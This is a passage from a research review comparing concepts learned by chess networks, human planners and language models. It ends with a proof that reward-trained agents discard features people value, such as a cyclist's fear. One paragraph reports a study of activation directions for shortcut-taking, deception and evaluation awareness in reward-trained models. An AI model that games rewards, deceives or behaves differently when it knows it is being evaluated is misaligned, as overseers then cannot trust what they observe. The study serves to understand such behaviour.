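| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. All four players improved, but the study doesn't show that they learned the concepts. Schut and colleagues note that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may just have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have tested this, as the random positions did for the student networks.

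The concepts in the puzzles also look less foreign than the word "novel" suggests. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero retreated the bishop to the same square, but only after using it to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but this weakness had a surprising consequence: several moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. In another puzzle, AlphaZero advanced a pawn that sheltered its own king. The grandmaster who studied that plan called it "not natural" but could explain its purpose.

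### Later work on chess networks

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, has since become the usual subject for this research. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a second set of networks to reproduce each layer's calculations with a small number of active *features*, rather than starting from a list of concepts. They looked at the squares where each feature was most active and proposed a chess rule to describe it. They then measured how often the rule held when the feature was active (precision) and how often the feature was active when the rule held (recall).

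A feature for the opponent's knights had 100% precision and recall. One for enemy pieces that a pawn could capture had 97.0% precision and 86.6% recall, while one for squares where the enemy queen threatened immediate checkmate had only 67.0% and 10.0%. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall partly to the network dividing a human concept among several narrower features. They list only features they could interpret, so these figures don't show how much of the network matches human concepts.

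The researchers also switched features off to test their effect on moves. In one position, Leela gave a pawn capture a higher probability (35.8%) than a checkmating queen move (28.8%). They traced the mistake to features that gave too much weight to a pawn's defensive role.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) explains that Leela's policy network can choose a move from a single board without search. Jenner and colleagues found in 2024 that the network still calculates some future moves internally, much as the Sokoban agent does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override this look-ahead, so a network may work out a good continuation and still not play it.

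*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) concludes, more pessimistically, that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking. The study probed a 270-million-parameter network trained on Stockfish's evaluations rather than through self-play. Probes could read six strategic concepts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but typically only 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. However, the probes would give the same result if the network used the concepts in its early layers and chose a move in its later ones, which is one of the explanations McGrath and colleagues gave for similar declines in AlphaZero.

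Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. The most accurate type of probe lost between 4 and 11 percentage points of accuracy. The researchers attribute the loss to memorised patterns in the network, which plays the variant much worse than standard chess. Part of the loss may come from the probes, which were trained on standard positions.

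### Winning chances and human habits

With perfect play by both sides, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss. A player who could calculate that result would need no other concept to evaluate a position, so the theories of abstraction don't directly predict that a chess player should keep the concepts of material or king safety. These concepts are useful only to players who can't calculate it, including people and AlphaZero. The overlap between AlphaZero's concepts and human ones therefore fits Abel's suggestion that learners with the same task and similar limits may form similar concepts.

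Material strongly predicts AlphaZero's value estimates early in training, and subtler concepts become predictive later. In rate-distortion theory, a learner with limited capacity gives priority to the facts that affect value most. The theory would predict this order if it also described the order of learning.

The choice of concepts also made a match more likely. Many of McGrath and colleagues' labels came from Stockfish, whose programmers kept the human concepts that help an engine win. Including what players find elegant, or hard to face when short of time, might have lowered the rate of agreement.

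A value-based theory would predict that people and AlphaZero differ where human habits don't track winning chances, and Schut and colleagues describe several examples. Players who are ahead often simplify the position to finish the game before they tire. Players in a drawn position may complicate it, hoping a human opponent will make a mistake. AlphaZero learns from the final result alone, with no discount for time, so a win in 30 moves counts the same as a win in 130. It trains only against itself, so its training doesn't reward learning which positions people find confusing.

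AlphaZero also differs from human players in how it applies rules of thumb that are right on average, such as keeping pawns in front of the king or not giving up a queen for lesser pieces. It seems to share the concepts behind these rules but makes exceptions more readily when a position calls for it.

When two moves are equally good, a value-based theory doesn't predict which one AlphaZero will choose, and the choice depends on the training run. In the Ruy Lopez opening, many experts now consider two of Black's replies on the third move equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times. Two of the networks strongly favoured one reply and two the other, each giving its preferred reply a probability between 86% and 93%.

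## Human planners: do people keep only what the task needs?

AlphaZero may share concepts with chess players because both keep what helps them win and ignore the rest. This explanation holds only if people simplify the world as they should according to the theories of abstraction. If they do, machines trained on other human tasks should also learn many human concepts. Psychologists have tested whether people simplify this way by giving them problems with unnecessary details and checking which details they take in.

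### Which obstacles people notice

*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) used mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Every maze had the same cross of black walls in the middle. The start, the goal and the seven blue obstacles changed from maze to maze, so people had to plan each route afresh.

Ho and colleagues call a simplified picture of a task a *construal*. In the mazes, a construal c is the set of obstacles that a person takes into account, and its value is

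VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where π_c is the best plan for a maze containing only those obstacles, U(π_c) is what that plan earns in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles in the set. Every step costs 1 point until the person reaches the goal.

Suppose an obstacle blocks the shortest route and the best detour takes 14 steps. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Ho and colleagues use, the detour loses about 13 points. A plan that ignores the obstacle runs into it and keeps pushing, which loses nearly 100. Including the obstacle in the construal deducts only 1 point, so it is well worth including. An obstacle in a corner, far from any good route, doesn't change the plan, so including it loses a point for no benefit. In the model, people choose construals partly at random, but at the standard setting, including the corner obstacle makes a construal about 22,000 times less likely than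 the same construal without it.

A construal can be a false model that leads to a good plan, like the delivery robot's model in which vases never break. This formula scores a construal higher for leaving out irrelevant details, which value equivalence only allows. It therefore predicts that people will overlook irrelevant obstacles even when all seven obstacles are in plain view.

In the first experiment, 161 people steered a dot through 12 mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Awareness ratings rose by 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each standard deviation increase in the model's prediction for an obstacle. The pattern also held when the obstacles vanished after the first step, which forced people to plan the whole route in advance.

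Nearness to the route could explain some of this, so Ho and colleagues designed mazes with obstacles that mattered to the plan but lay far from the best path. Afterwards, 78 people had to pick an obstacle's real position from two options. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.9 times as high for each standard deviation increase in the model's prediction.

Two control groups never had to plan. One group looked at the same mazes for the same length of time while waiting for a red dot to appear. The other followed breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route. The model still predicted the planners' memory after Ho and colleagues accounted for what the control groups remembered. Its coefficient for accuracy fell only from 0.65 to 0.58, but its coefficient for confidence fell from 0.104 to 0.039. Looking and moving therefore seem to explain much of the pattern in people's confidence but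 little of the pattern in their accuracy.

In another version, people had to uncover hidden obstacles with the mouse, and they more often uncovered the ones in the model's construals. Ho and colleagues also compared their value-guided model with ten other predictors, including an obstacle's distance from the route and how often a standard search program would hit it. For each of nine measures of awareness, memory and mouse movements, removing the value-guided model from the combined analysis reduced the fit the most or second most.

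### Simplifying without solving the problem first

These results show that people's choice of obstacles roughly matches the formula's, but they don't show how people choose. Seven obstacles allow 128 construals, and Ho and colleagues' program finds the best one by planning a route for each and testing it in the real maze. Planning once with all seven obstacles would take a person less effort. Ho and colleagues say that their procedure isn't meant to describe what happens in the mind.

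Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a cheaper process:

1. Plan a route using only the obstacles noticed so far.
2. Follow the route in imagination, checking each step against the visible maze.
3. If an obstacle is in the way, add it to memory and plan again.
4. Gradually forget obstacles that haven't mattered for a while.

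The just-in-time planner never calculates whether an obstacle affects the outcome. Suppose two routes look equally short, but an obstacle blocks one of them further on. The value-guided model always includes that obstacle, while the just-in-time model adds it only after starting down the blocked route. In 40 randomly generated mazes, the just-in-time model kept fewer obstacles on average than the value-guided one. Chen and colleagues also scored each model on the length of its route, the computation it used and the number of obstacles it kept. The just-in-time model scored best under most weightings of these measures. The value-guided model scored best only when computation had no weight and the number of obstacles had little.

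Chen and colleagues then reanalysed the maze data and ran new experiments in which people predicted where a ball would land after falling through obstacles. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's behaviour.

| Task | What people did | Value-guided | Just-in-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Remembered obstacle positions | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Mazes with hidden obstacles, first experiment | Uncovered obstacles | 0.65 | 0.88 |
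| Mazes with hidden obstacles, second experiment | Uncovered obstacles | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Falling ball | Remembered obstacle positions | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Falling ball, with scenes chosen to separate the models | Remembered obstacle positions | −0.65 | 0.84 |

The models make nearly the same predictions for the ordinary memory tests, so those results hardly distinguish them. The last row is the most informative. In those scenes, the ball was sure to hit some obstacles that didn't change which of five sections of the floor it landed in. It would hit others only about half the time, but those greatly affected where it landed. The value-guided model keeps only the obstacles that change the outcome, but people better remembered the ones the ball was sure to hit.

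This result counts against the formula but not against the idea that people economise. Someone who imagines the ball's path has to include every bounce, even one that turns out not to matter. The obstacle is an intermediate result, like the arrows in the Sokoban agent's plan. People therefore keep what their method of finding the answer requires, which can differ from what the answer depends on.

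The tasks also suit a just-in-time planner because the scene stays visible and nothing else moves, so looking again takes little effort. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone crossing their home town may recall useful landmarks before planning a route, and that a fuller theory would combine both models.

Attention adds details that neither account requires. Castanheira et al. (*How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*) found in three sets of maze data that people's awareness of an obstacle also depended on the obstacles around it. This spillover was stronger in some people than in others. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends the value-guided model to driving and adds biases in what drivers attend to. A driver who is about to overtake should represent the cars in the passing lane as well as the car in front, but a biased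 driver may not.

### Compression that carries over to new tasks

People finish a maze in seconds but keep most of their concepts for years. Those concepts could still come from compression if simplifying one task also helps with the next.

People apply what they have learned about one stimulus to similar stimuli, and do so less as the similarity decreases. Sims (2018) explained this pattern by *efficient coding*, the principle that perception should work as well as its limited capacity allows. *Humans learn generalizable representations through efficient coding* (2025) adds this principle to reinforcement learning, so that the learner maximises reward using the simplest representation that suffices.

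Suppose someone sees four pictures equally often and has to press the left key for two of them and the right key for the others. Identifying the picture takes 2 bits, but knowing which pair it belongs to takes only 1 bit and earns the same reward. An efficient learner therefore stores only which pair the picture belongs to. If one "left" picture later calls for a new response, this learner will try that response on the other "left" picture too. A learner with a separate entry for each picture has to learn the other picture's new response from scratch.

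In the 2025 study's two experiments on human generalisation, models with efficient coding reached human-level performance, but conventional reinforcement learning models did not. A learner can thus prepare for new tasks without trying to predict them, as long as situations that were alike in the old task remain alike in the new one. If the two "left" pictures later call for different responses, the same compression will cause errors.

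People also reuse whole solutions. Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025), in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, trained 38 people on one set of tasks and tested them on another, where they reused old solutions selectively, depending on the rewards. This fits a method in which a learner remembers what each solution leads to and recalculates its value when the rewards change. Suppose a route passes three apples, worth 1 point each, and one pear, worth nothing. The route is worth 3 points. If pears later become worth 5 points each, it is worth 8. A learner can calculate this only if it remembered the pear when pears were worth nothing, and an agent that compressed strictly for the original reward would have forgotten it.

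### Building blocks for problems not yet seen

Someone who expects the rewards to change has reason to remember the pear. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people choose what to keep with future tasks in mind. Participants built black-and-white patterns on a 10-by-10 grid from a few basic shapes and seven operations, such as adding, overlapping or reflecting. They could save anything they had made as a *helper* and reuse it in later patterns.

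A standard way to score a set of helpers is by the work it saves:

CU = Σ |h| · occ(h),

where |h| is the number of elements in helper h, occ(h) is the number of solutions it appears in, and the sum runs over all the helpers. (A helper's appearances inside another saved helper don't count.) Existing programs choose the helpers that would have saved the most work on past patterns, which is retrospective compression. Prospective compression also counts the patterns that the learner expects to meet later.

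Suppose four patterns share a part with 5 elements and each adds 2 more, so a complete pattern has 7. After the first pattern, saving the complete pattern scores 7 and saving the shared part scores 5. Over all four patterns, the shared part scores 20, while the first complete pattern still scores 7. A retrospective learner saves the complete pattern, while a learner who expects more patterns of the same kind saves the shared part.

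The study ran two experiments with 30 people each. In Experiment 1, each of 14 patterns extended an earlier one, so looking back was a good strategy. In Experiment 2, 16 patterns came in groups of four that shared a hidden part. Hernandez Cano and colleagues compared people's helpers with those of six models:

| Model | Which helpers it saves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No library | None | Ran out of computation in both experiments |
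| Greedy | Each finished pattern | Failed from the ninth pattern of Experiment 2 |
| Probabilistic | Random steps from its solutions | Failed on the last four patterns of Experiment 1 |
| Retrospective | Parts that save most on past patterns | Did about as well as people in Experiment 1, worse in Experiment 2 |
| Language model | Whatever GPT-5.2 proposes | Saved less work than people's helpers in both experiments |
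| Language model with history | The same, after seeing earlier solutions | Saved less work than people's helpers in both experiments |

The comparison measures how much work the helpers would save over the whole series, including patterns still to come. In Experiment 2, people's helpers stayed close to the best set someone could have chosen knowing the full series. People needed about four or five steps per pattern, compared with nearly ten when building from the basic shapes alone.

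This is evidence that people don't just compress the past, but it is weaker evidence that they predict the future. Hernandez Cano and colleagues did not build a model that infers what kind of pattern is coming, so they could not test whether such a model would choose the same helpers as people. In the example above, a retrospective learner would also prefer the common part after the second pattern, when its score reaches 10. The retrospective model in the study could save only parts of its own solutions, so some of people's advantage may have come from solving the patterns differently. The comparison also used the helpers that people saved most often as a group, which removes individual slips, but one person's collection may have been much less useful.

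Abel's thesis on concepts in bounded rationality gives a general reason to expect people to keep things that their current task doesn't need. No limited set of concepts is best for every environment, because someone facing only one environment could drop the concepts that help only in others and use the space for finer distinctions that help in this one. A set of concepts that suits a person's whole life will therefore include some that don't help in a given maze.

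This argument makes it harder to test whether people compress for value. Almost any distinction might help with some future task, so a researcher could explain every apparently useless concept by imagining a task where it helps. Experiment 2 avoids the problem because the researchers fixed the later patterns in advance. Researchers can't do the same for concepts that people bring from everyday life, because nobody knows the full set of tasks those concepts serve.

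### Distinctions that outlast a person's values

Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. She no longer cares about the rule against mixing meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks "meat or dairy?" If she had asked "spicy or not?", she might have eaten something else. Her old values remain in her *state space*, the set of situations and options she distinguishes when making a decision.

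Aronowitz accepts that values could in principle determine a state space. For example, three robots in the same hedge maze could need different state spaces. A robot that trims the hedges would have to represent their height, one that looks for the exit would need only a floor plan, and one that clears the paths would need the weight of each obstacle. Given the reward, the likely mazes and the penalty for computation, a designer could use Ho and colleagues' formula to choose each robot's state space. An observer could then guess each robot's job from the distinctions it draws, but those distinctions would only reflect the reward.

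Human state spaces also have other sources. Aronowitz draws on research into how people divide a stream of activity into events. Most people separate being indoors from being outdoors, for example, but some divisions depend on language. French speakers tend to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, while German speakers often describe the whole movement with one verb. In 2018 Gerwien and von Stutterheim asked speakers of both languages to watch videos and press a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it at a change of direction. In Masha's case, personal history is another source, though Aronowitz knows of no experiment that has tested whether past values persist in this way.

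People can have good reason to keep old divisions of their state space. Someone who rebuilt it whenever their values changed would have to translate everything they had learned into the new categories, and might have to translate it back if their values changed again.

Aronowitz concludes that a state space is part of what a person values. In another example, Hamza wants to protect birds and is buying windows. He compares single with double glazing, although he knows that a visible coating matters more. Suppose a coated window kills one bird a year and an uncoated one kills nine, and that 60% of the shop's double-glazed windows are coated but only 40% of its single-glazed ones. Choosing double glazing would then lead to an average of 4.2 deaths a year per window instead of 5.8, while choosing a coated window would lead to one.

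Under the theories of abstraction, the 3.2 extra deaths are a value loss, and Hamza should change his categories. Aronowitz says that if Hamza keeps making this kind of mistake, he is ambivalent about birds, and could resolve the conflict by changing either his categories or his goals. Zaid, by contrast, didn't care about birds, but has picked up his brother's habit of dividing the world in ways that matter to birds. On Aronowitz's view, this gives Zaid a reason to start caring about them, because it is better for his values to be consistent.

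The psychological evidence supports the claim about sources better than the claim about values. A critic can agree that Masha's categories come from her past and affect her lunch, yet describe her as a secular person with an old habit. Aronowitz replies that the choice of description matters in practice, because only one of the two lets Zaid's new distinctions count as a reason to change his goals. But this reply will persuade only people who already think Zaid has such a reason, and Aronowitz is unsure whether that is intuitive. Hamza may not find it easy to change his categories either. Abel doubts that people can change their concepts by reflection alone, and leaves open whether training would help.

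The maze experiments don't contradict Aronowitz. Ho and colleagues fixed the squares and the moves in advance, and their model selects only which obstacles to include, so it can't show whether people would have divided the maze that way themselves. The obstacles were also new in every maze, so people hadn't already learned to value them. A closer test would teach people to value one feature, stop rewarding it, and then check whether they still noticed it and whether it still affected their choices.

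So far, the assumption that people compress for value holds best over short periods. When the problem is new, the goal is clear and someone else has defined the parts, people ignore most of what they don't need, except details that come up as they reason or that lie near something important. Over a series of related problems, they also keep what is likely to be useful later. A machine trained on a single reward might therefore pick out much the same features as a person doing the same task, but its training would not lead it to learn the other distinctions that the person brings to the task.

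It is harder to show that some of those other distinctions serve no purpose at all. Marking a change of direction didn't help the French speakers with the videos, but they need to notice such changes whenever they describe a movement in French.

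## Word categories in people and language models

French speakers mark changes of direction because of the language they speak, and a language model gets nearly all its concepts from language. Developers first train it to predict words in an enormous amount of human-written text, and only later reward it for good answers. Unlike AlphaZero, it benefits from learning any distinction that affects what people write, even one that doesn't affect its later rewards. But the model might predict the words "robin" and "penguin" well without grouping the two birds together as people do.

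### Robins, penguins and chairs

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 language models with data from three classic psychology studies, two by Rosch (1973, 1975) and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978). In these studies, people rated how well items fit a category, such as how good an example of furniture a chair is. The studies cover 1,049 items and show where people draw the boundaries of a category and how typical they find its members. For example, people find a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

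The models had between 300 million and 72 billion learned parameters. Most were *decoders* such as Llama, which predict each word from the words before it. Others were *encoders* such as BERT, which also use the words that follow. Shani and colleagues added two older programs, Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word a single fixed list of numbers, or *embedding*. The newer models also start with a fixed embedding for each word, but then use the surrounding text to adjust it over many layers.

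To test category boundaries, the researchers sorted each model's embeddings with k-means, which divides items into a chosen number of clusters so that each item is as close as possible to its cluster's average. They compared the clusters with human categories using a score that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for a chance match. Every model scored above chance, with an average of about 0.45 for the fixed embeddings and 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

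These levels are uncertain. Shani and colleagues report an average of 0.45, but their detailed results for fixed embeddings range from −0.02 to 0.29. Choosing each model's best layer also raises the score, because the highest of many scores will be above average even if the layers differ only by chance.

The models did worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this with the human ratings. Across the three datasets, the correlation was 0.12 to 0.16 for the fixed embeddings of Llama 3.1 70B, 0.25 to 0.38 for BERT-large, and 0.35 to 0.44 for Word2Vec, from 2013. In most models, the layer that best matched human boundaries matched typicality even less well. As with a low probe score, a model with a low correlation may still represent typicality in another form.

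### Why compact categories are not always better

Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress their concepts more efficiently than people do. They score a set of categories C for items X by

L = I(X; C) + β · (1/|X|) Σ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²,

where eᵢ is the embedding of item i, ē is the average embedding of its category, and the sum runs over all the items. The first term is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is, so it is small when there are few, broad categories. The second is the spread within categories. A lower L is better, and β, which sets the balance between the terms, is 1. The score adapts rate-distortion theory, with spread as the error.

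The models' clusters had a lower L than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues take this to mean that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that help them reason flexibly.

A lower L does not necessarily mean better categories. Suppose a model places five animals along a line, with the robin at 0, the sparrow at 1, the penguin at 5, the trout at 6 and the salmon at 7. People would divide them into birds and fish, but k-means puts the penguin with the fish because it lies closer to them.

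| Grouping | Bits about which animal it is | Spread | L | Bits about whether it breathes air | Bits about whether it swims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds / fish | 0.97 | 2.90 | 3.87 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Robin and sparrow / the rest | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.47 | 0.42 | 0.97 |

The second grouping is much more compact and is better for someone who needs to know which animals swim, but the first is better for someone who needs to know which ones breathe air. L doesn't measure either kind of usefulness, because it is based on the assumption that distance in the embedding captures everything relevant about an item. Shani and colleagues say they made this assumption because they had no outside measure of relevance for their items.

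The comparison also favours the models. People's ratings don't provide coordinates, so the spread of a human category has to be measured in a model's embedding, and k-means is designed to minimise spread in that same embedding. Human categories could score better only by using fewer bits. If researchers ran k-means on a map of people's similarity judgements, it would probably score better than the human categories there too. The result depends on units as well, since doubling every number in an embedding quadruples the spread without changing any category.

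A more compact set of categories doesn't seem to make a model more capable either. Across 13 models, Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation between L and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (r = −0.20).

### Colour names

Human categories look much more efficient when researchers can say what the words are for. For colour names, one purpose is to let a listener work out which colour the speaker saw. The *information bottleneck*, another theory of compression, scores a vocabulary by

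I(M; W) − β I(W; U),

where M is the speaker's impression of the colour, W is the word and U is the actual colour. The first term is the vocabulary's complexity, and the second rewards words that tell the listener more about the colour. In 2018 Zaslavsky and colleagues found that colour names in many languages are close to the best possible trade-off. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) makes a similar case for other kinds of words.

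Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, asked 39 language models to name 330 colours in English. Many models' answers matched those of English speakers poorly, despite the models' training on huge amounts of English. Larger models did better, as did models with *instruction tuning*, which is further training to follow requests. Gemini 2.0 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 came closest to English speakers.

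The models might have learned the English names from text, so Imel and Zaslavsky also had four of them learn invented vocabularies. They assigned the words to colours at random, showed a model some examples, and asked it to label all 330 colours. A sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. Over successive rounds, the vocabularies became more efficient and more like those of human languages, coming close to the theoretical limit on efficiency after about four rounds. Only Gemini produced the full range of simple and complex vocabularies found in human languages, while the others settled on simple ones.

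Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that these models share a human bias towards efficient categories. Their prompts never mentioned colour and described each colour by three numbers, but those numbers were standard colour codes, which are common online. When they repeated the test with circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them, Gemini struggled with numbers and needed pictures. They suggest that online text doesn't connect such numbers with shapes. Human writing may therefore also have helped the models group the colours, even though the prompts didn't name them.

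### Which things are most alike?

Similarity judgements allow a broader comparison. Hebart and colleagues collected 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects from 12,340 people. For each judgement, a person picked the odd one out of three objects. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) used these judgements in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. They asked 77 language models 35,000 questions each about 128 of the objects, including "lion", "banjo" and "car". In each question, the model chose which of two objects was more similar to a third.

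They used the answers to build a 30-dimensional similarity map for each model. They rotated, shifted and rescaled each map to fit the human one as closely as possible, then calculated the share of the variation in the human map that it explained (R²). An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of a good fit, with a coefficient of 0.13 in an analysis that included the models' other properties. The coefficient for layer width was about 0.05. Larger models also fitted better (r = 0.45), but size had no significant effect once the analysis included these other properties. Training on images as well as text was associated with a slightly worse fit, although the sample contained few such models. The results for instruction tuning also held for 213 emotion words.

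Models that scored higher on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult questions, tended to fit the human map better (a correlation of 0.74), but some models fitted it better than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 despite much lower scores. FastText, a small program that gives each word a fixed embedding, also did notably well. Models agreed with people more about furniture and containers than about animals and food. They agreed less about words with several meanings.

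A single map may also make a model's concepts look more fixed than they are. Suresh and colleagues (2023), cited in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025), found that people's conceptual structure was consistent across cultures, while language models' conceptual structure changed with the task. The language model in Halvagal and colleagues' maze likewise grouped junctions differently when the prompt changed.

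### What reward training changes

Instruction tuning can include training on example answers, on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and on rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Studdiford and colleagues compared versions of OLMo, Instella and Llama saved between these stages. The fit with people improved after the first two kinds of training but changed less after training on checkable rewards. This pattern is tentative because few developers release such intermediate versions.

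The improvement may come from better answers rather than new concepts. A model trained only to predict text may represent a lion as more similar to a tiger than to a banjo, yet fail to answer the question properly. In line with this, the fit correlated at 0.68 with scores on a test of how well models follow instructions.

Imel and Zaslavsky found that OLMo 2's colour naming became only slightly more like that of English speakers while the model learned to predict text, and improved most during instruction tuning. Shani and colleagues studied the activations of an earlier OLMo model instead of its answers, and found that clusters in the activations approached human categories much sooner. The clusters' score for matching human categories rose from near 0 to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps of learning to predict text. Although the studies used different models and categories,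 they suggest that activations may match human categories well before a model's answers do.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, measured activations for three concepts before and after reward training on programming problems: taking shortcuts, deception, and awareness of being evaluated. For each concept, they wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in that concept and averaged the differences in activations to get a direction. The directions computed after training had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with those computed before.

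This result covers only three concepts in two small models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, after one kind of training. It shows that these distinctions remained readable in almost the same way, but not that the models still used them as before, or that categories such as "bird" would be equally stable. Still, reward training starts from a network that already has many concepts, and it may do little to remove those that don't affect the reward.

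### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Networks might also come to represent the world in similar ways without copying people. In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. They claimed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. The idea resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis.

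Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly, and the ten other captions that a language model represented as most similar to the image's caption. They then counted how many of these captions belonged to the ten images. Language models that predicted text better had more matches with vision models.

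Similarity scores between networks can rise even when their representations are not converging. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some measures also increase with the number of activations in a layer, even when the networks are unrelated.

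To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs at random, calculated the highest score again, and repeated this many times. They counted only agreement above the level that shuffling produced. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence disappeared on measures that compare whole representations. Networks still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other.

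Even this agreement may be coarse. In a set of 1,024 images, a vision model and a language model may choose the same neighbour for a car because there are few other cars. In a larger set, as Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) describe in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the team expanded the search from 1,024 to 15 million images, the share of matching neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in the larger sets. Agreement between text and images remained stable only if the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set, which makes the test less demanding.

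The captions account for part of the gap. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) points out that a single caption leaves out so much of a scene that even two models that represented the scene identically would not seem to agree perfectly. Koepke and colleagues tested captions of up to 500 words. Agreement rose with caption length at first but levelled off between 100 and 250 words, when it was still well below the agreement between two vision models. They conclude that text and vision models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

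Evidence also conflicts on whether better language models agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that newer language models no longer agreed more with vision models as their scores on reasoning tests rose. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the trend continued for newer models when the captions were clean and informative. Across 21 language models, the correlation between agreement with a vision model and MMLU scores was 0.66 with detailed captions written by people and 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions. It was still 0.59 after the researchers cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so clarity seems to matter more than length. However, they measured agreement using ten neighbours among 1,024 images, so their result supports convergence on broad categories but doesn't answer the objection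 about details. The best pairs of a language model and a vision model shared just over 30% of their neighbours, compared with about 50% for two models of the same kind.

These studies leave open whether models group things as people do. Koepke and colleagues found that six language models ranked the similarities between items of the same category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But models that learn from much the same text can resemble each other in ways that people don't share. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on images and text converge on 21 common colour terms, while studies of people find 11 basic ones. The models agree well with people on typical reds and blues but much less on colours between the familiar categories.

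## Features the reward leaves out

Language models pick up many human distinctions from text before any reward training, but an agent trained only on a reward starts without them. A self-driving car whose reward counts only journey time and collisions, for example, can treat a frightened cyclist and a calm one alike. Such examples suggest that an agent which compresses its world to preserve value tends to discard what matters to people, though whether it discards a given feature depends on how that feature is related to the reward.

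### Four kinds of feature

| Relation to the reward | Example for the car | What bisimulation does |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | Whether the car has arrived | Keeps it |
| Needed to obtain reward | Whether the light ahead is red | Keeps it |
| Merely correlated with reward | A blue sign, if one stood at every destination in training | Drops it, though a learner may confuse it with the destination |
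| None of these | Whether a cyclist is frightened, if frightened cyclists ride no differently | Drops it |

The last row takes only a few lines to prove. Write each state as (x, y), where y is the cyclist's fright and x is everything else. By assumption, the reward depends only on x and the action a, and so do the chances of each next x. Now group the states by x alone. Two states in the same group have the same reward for every action. Their chance of landing in the group for x′ is

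Σ P(x′, y′ | x, y, a) = P(x′ | x, a),

where the sum runs over all values of y′. The right-hand side doesn't contain y, so this chance is also the same for both states. The grouping therefore meets both conditions for bisimulation. The coarsest bisimulation can only merge these groups further, so it also merges any two states that differ only in y.

The proof doesn't depend on how much people mind the fright. It holds even if the car causes the fright, because y′ may depend on x, y and a in any way. All the coarser abstractions in Li, Walsh and Littman's ordering also merge these states.

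But the proof doesn't show that agents tend to discard what people value. That depends on how many of the features people value are unrelated to the reward, and nobody has counted them. There may be fewer than the example suggests. A real cyclist who is frightened may swerve, so a car rewarded for avoiding collisions needs to represent that fear. Trained networks also keep a lot of information that the theory allows them to drop, as DreamerV3 did with the position of an irrelevant object.

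A bounded agent, however, may drop a feature that has only a small effect on reward. Suppose the car loses 1 point for every second until it arrives and 1,000 points for a collision. If the cyclist's fright raises the chance of a collision by 1 in 100,000, it lowers the car's expected reward by 0.01 points, as much as a delay of a hundredth of a second. A car short of memory should therefore drop the cyclist's fright before almost anything that affects its arrival time, however much people care about the fright.

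### Features the agent knows about and sacrifices

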